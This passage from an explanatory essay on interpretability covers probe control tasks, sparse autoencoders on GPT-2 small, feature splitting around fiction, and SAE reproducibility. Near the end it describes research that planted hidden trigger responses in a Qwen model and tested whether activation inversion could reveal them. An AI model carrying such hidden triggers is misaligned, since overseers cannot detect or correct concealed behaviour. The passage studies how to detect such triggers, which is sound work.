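Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. In their control task for parts of speech, each word gets a fixed random label, so "dog" might always belong to class 7. The probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels has a selectivity of only 2 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

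A probe for fiction might memorise authors. To test for this, a control would give each author a random label and put passages by the same author in both halves of the data. If the probe scored 90% on the real fiction labels and 85% on the random ones, it could be doing little more than recognising authors. The control wouldn't show whether the probe relied on something else that all the fiction shares, such as its source.

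### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

A sparse autoencoder first turns the residual vector x into a long list of feature activations, f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, and x̂ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector. Training minimises

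loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity, so the network has to represent each token with few features. A larger λ means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

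In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Bloom trained one autoencoder on the residual stream entering each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Each has about 25,000 features and was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. At layer 8, about 65 features are active on an average token. Replacing the real vectors with the reconstructions raises GPT-2's prediction loss from about 3.3 to 3.45, so the features leave out some information that the model uses.

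The penalty can also lead an autoencoder to learn features that add no new concepts. Suppose GPT-2 had perpendicular directions for fantasy and romance, and a fantasy romance needed one unit of each. Two active features would incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature halfway between them would need an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, so an autoencoder with spare entries could lower the penalty by learning "fantasy romance" as a separate feature.

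There is evidence that feature directions in GPT-2 small can be broken down into more basic ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions that a first had learned. It approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. An "Einstein" feature broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

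### "Fiction" in a growing dictionary

Researchers often call an autoencoder's list of features a dictionary. As the dictionary grows, a broad feature may split into narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. Bloom published dictionaries of several sizes for the input to layer 8, and Neuronpedia lists features with fiction-related labels in many of them.

The table shows shortened labels. GPT-4o mini wrote the label for feature 24281, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the rest. The last column is an interpretation of the tokens whose scores each feature raises most.

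| Entries | Feature | Label | Promoted tokens | Active on | What it may track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | Feature 191 | storytelling or fictional events | "same", "latter", "slightest", "entirety" | 4.021% | the word "the" |
| 1,536 | Feature 1195 | fictional characters, perhaps from a script | "]", "edit", "Spoiler" | 0.857% | text in square brackets |
| 3,072 | Feature 2576 | characters in stories | "acters", "istics", "arcs", "assassination" | 0.620% | the word "character" |
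| 3,072 | Feature 2341 | names, possibly from literature or folklore | "berto", "ilyn", "frey", "abeth" | 1.359% | the start of a first name |
| 12,288 | Feature 409 | world-building and fictional elements | "happen", "transpired", "unfolded" | 0.073% | talk of events |
| 12,288 | Feature 9770 | science fiction novels | "seamlessly", "effortlessly", "curated" | 1.357% | admiring descriptions |
| 24,576 | Feature 24281 | the genre of fiction | "anthology", "fiction", "novelist" | 0.030% | writing about fiction |
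| 24,576 | Feature 13737 | fiction or fantastical elements | "astical", "astically", "asia" | 0.050% | words starting with "fant" |
| 24,576 | Feature 1887 | well-known fictional characters | "atton", "ategy", "icken" | 0.022% | words starting with "Str" |
| 24,576 | Feature 18636 | specific books or series | "Souls", "Abbey", "Worlds", "Testament" | 0.039% | titles |

Most of the promoted tokens don't fit the labels. "Happened" and "transpired" are as common in news as in novels, and "character assassination" usually refers to attacks on a politician's reputation. The labels alone look like a clear example of feature splitting, in which storytelling seems to divide into characters and names, then into world-building and science fiction, and finally into individual books.

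Only features 24281 and 18636 look like good matches, and both seem to track mentions of fiction or fiction as a topic. Feature 13737 may respond to the start of words such as "fantastical", so it would detect a mention at best. None of the ten features seems to detect the genre itself. These readings could be wrong, because a feature that responds to stories might promote unrelated words, and the pages for these features don't show the texts that activate them.

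Showing that a feature has split requires comparing directions rather than labels. Leask and colleagues did this with eight GPT-2 small dictionaries, from 768 to 98,304 entries, which appear to be the same set. They matched each feature in a larger dictionary to the most similar direction in a smaller one and treated a cosine similarity below 0.7 as a sign that the feature was new. By that measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest. One of these features responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary also reconstructed tokens particularly poorly where this feature was active.

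A small dictionary may therefore have no fiction feature even if GPT-2 represents fiction clearly. With 768 entries, about 35 features are active on each token, so the average feature is active on 4.6% of tokens. With 24,576 entries, the average is 0.17%. A feature for writing about fiction, active on 0.03% of tokens, would be a poor use of one of 768 entries. Templeton and colleagues similarly report that a concept's frequency seems to determine how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for it.

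### Other layers, and other training texts

Bloom's main release contains more convincing features, though they also concern writing about fiction. The features at layers 2 and 4 seem closely tied to the word itself, while those at layers 7 to 10 promote a wider range of words and are active far more often.

| Layer | Feature | Label | Promoted tokens | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Science fiction feature | mentions of science fiction | "fiction", "novels", "novelist" | 0.010% |
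| 4 | Feature 8935 | works of fiction or literary genres | "fiction", "novels", "anthology" | 0.013% |
| 7 | Feature 8378 | fictional books or novels | "characters", "protagonist", "storyline", "narrator" | 0.956% |
| 8 | Feature 2610 | storytelling or narratives | "characters", "protagonist", "actors", "vampires" | 0.373% |
| 9 | Feature 15359 | high-concept fantasy | "ampunk", "genre", "cinematic", "comedy" | 0.645% |
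| 10 | Feature 14439 | literary genres | "sci", "futuristic", "thriller", "dystopian" | 0.511% |

The later features promote words like "protagonist" and "storyline", which a reviewer would use but a novelist rarely writes. Feature 2610 might still be active throughout a story, but GPT-4o mini's label for it, which describes the plots of films and stories, fits a synopsis better. Another layer-8 feature on Neuronpedia promotes "laureate", "manuscript" and "poetry", which also suggests writing about literature. A layer-9 feature there, labelled as proper nouns from a fantasy world or franchise, could respond equally to a novel and to a fan's encyclopedia of it.

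The dictionaries may still contain a feature for stories. An explainer model given five passages of narrative might label that feature "physical movements" or "past-tense verbs", and a search of the catalogue for "fiction" would then miss it. A better approach is to run labelled stories and non-fiction through the autoencoder and rank all 24,576 features by how well they separate the two groups, using the same corrections and held-out texts as in a search over neurons.

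The result would also depend on the autoencoder's training data. Bloom's autoencoders were trained on web pages cut into pieces of at most 128 tokens, so they had little opportunity to learn a feature that needs several pages of context. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues studied the direction associated with refusing requests in a small chat model, and found that autoencoders trained on chat transcripts represented it with fewer, more interpretable features than ones trained on The Pile did. An autoencoder trained on novels might find distinctions between kinds of fiction that one trained on web pages would miss, but it might not learn a feature for fiction itself, because all its training text would be fiction.

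### Are SAE features better than neurons?

Templeton and colleagues compared SAE features with MLP neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model than GPT-2. Their autoencoder was applied to the residual stream halfway through the model and had about a million features. They correlated a random sample of these features with every MLP neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The features weren't strongly correlated with any residual coordinate either.

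This shows that the features differ from single neurons, but not that they are more meaningful. To test that, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus write explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then use them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features on average. The features also scored higher on a test of how well each explanation matched the texts that activated the feature or neuron.

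Both tests favour units with a simple description. They provide less evidence about whether a feature is active on *all* the texts that fit its label, which Templeton and colleagues found difficult to measure. Still, features are probably easier to interpret than neurons, so a researcher who examines units one by one should get more useful labels from an SAE.

Other researchers argue that MLP neurons are good enough for tracing how a model produces a particular answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the research lab Transluce, claims that they are as sparse a basis as SAE features for this purpose. In its test on subject–verb agreement, a circuit of around a hundred neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour.

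The two findings are compatible because a typical neuron can be hard to interpret across all text while a small group of neurons still explains the model's behaviour on one task. For fiction, this suggests that a group of MLP neurons chosen by their effect on predictions might work as well as an SAE feature, but it is not evidence that residual coordinates would.

Someone who already has labelled stories may not need a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained on ordinary activations, using 113 datasets. They included conditions in which SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. A probe trained on ordinary activations is therefore a sensible first test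 of whether GPT-2 separates fiction from non-fiction, and an autoencoder is more useful for discovering what else the probe's direction might contain.

### Would another training run find the same features?

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so a second run can produce a different dictionary from the same model and data. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, who found that two such runs on Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their features.

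Delisle and Tan trained five autoencoders with 3,072 features each on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 6. When comparing two runs, they counted a feature as shared if the other run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 47% of features were shared. They then ranked the features by how much GPT-2's predictions worsened when they removed each one. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no match in the other run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

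They traced this to the dominant direction that massive activations create in the residual stream. An autoencoder can rebuild a vector along that direction, v, in many ways. One run might learn v + u and v − u, which add up to 2v because the u parts cancel. Another might learn v + z and v − z. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the features don't match. Removing v + u also leaves −u uncancelled, which can badly damage the predictions even if u has no role in the model. A feature can therefore look important because of how the autoencoder split the vector into features.

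The correction subtracts the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the output. In GPT-2, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 5.5% to 73%. For an existing dictionary, leaving out the roughly 2% of features that overlap most with the dominant direction raised that share to 77.5%. Neither method makes the whole dictionary reproducible. After retraining with the correction, about 44% of all features were shared, slightly fewer than before.

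Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. The unstable autoencoders were TopK, which limits the number of active features but doesn't penalize their size. Delisle and Tan also trained GPT-2 autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on activations, the design Bloom used. In those, all of the top 50 features and 78% of the whole dictionary recurred. There is therefore less reason to doubt the fiction-related features in Bloom's dictionaries than the headline result suggests, although more than one in five features might still disappear in another run.

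Massive activations also make reconstructions look better than they are. Delisle and Tan's TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 left only about 0.5% of the total variance unexplained, but about 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If GPT-2 represents genre as a subtle difference between texts, that information could easily be in the missing 14%. Training a fiction probe separately on the original activations, the reconstructions and the errors would test this. If the probe worked well on the errors, the features would be missing some information about fiction.

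### Generating text for any direction

All of these methods produce a direction that the researcher still has to interpret. Researchers usually search a collection for the texts that activate the direction most, but this can find only what the collection contains. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model to write such texts instead. They inserted a direction into the residual stream of a copy of Qwen3.6-27B and had the copy generate text. They then ran the text through the original model and rewarded the copy according to the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the activations on any of the last 16 tokens. Training needs no human labels, and anyone can check a generated text by running it through the original model.

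The researchers tested the method on directions whose meaning they already knew. They made one for each of 334 concepts by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the concept from ten options based on eight generated texts.

| Source of the evidence | Correct concept chosen |
|---|---|
| Generated texts | 95.8% |
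| Natural-language autoencoder, which describes the direction in words | 92.8% |
| Top texts from a search of 10 million tokens | 61.4% |
| Texts from the untrained copy | 19.5% |

The top two methods did not differ statistically significantly, but both did much better than searching a collection of texts. A set of eight generated texts activated 89% of SAE features that De Schamphelaere and colleagues had held out from training, and for 30% of features it produced a higher activation than any text in the collection.

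The method did worse on directions that detect an exact string than on those that detect a theme. The researchers trained small additions to Qwen that responded to either a theme, such as Norway, or a three-digit code. They then gave the generator the direction that detected the trigger. For themes, 69% of the generated texts named the trigger, but for codes, none did. So the method would probably be better at revealing that a direction responds to romance than that it responds to one publisher's copyright notice, although either direction could separate romance novels from other texts.

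Generated texts are still top-activating examples, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues found them less varied than texts from a collection. An explainer model wrote worse descriptions of SAE features when given generated texts than when given ordinary ones.

In principle, the same method could take a single GPT-2 coordinate as its direction, but the published results are for Qwen. A copy of GPT-2 small might write too poorly to be useful. The 95.8% success rate comes from directions built to represent a concept, and a single coordinate may not represent one. The generator would produce text even for a meaningless direction, so a test on GPT-2 would need to mix the coordinates with random directions and have readers interpret the texts without knowing which is which.
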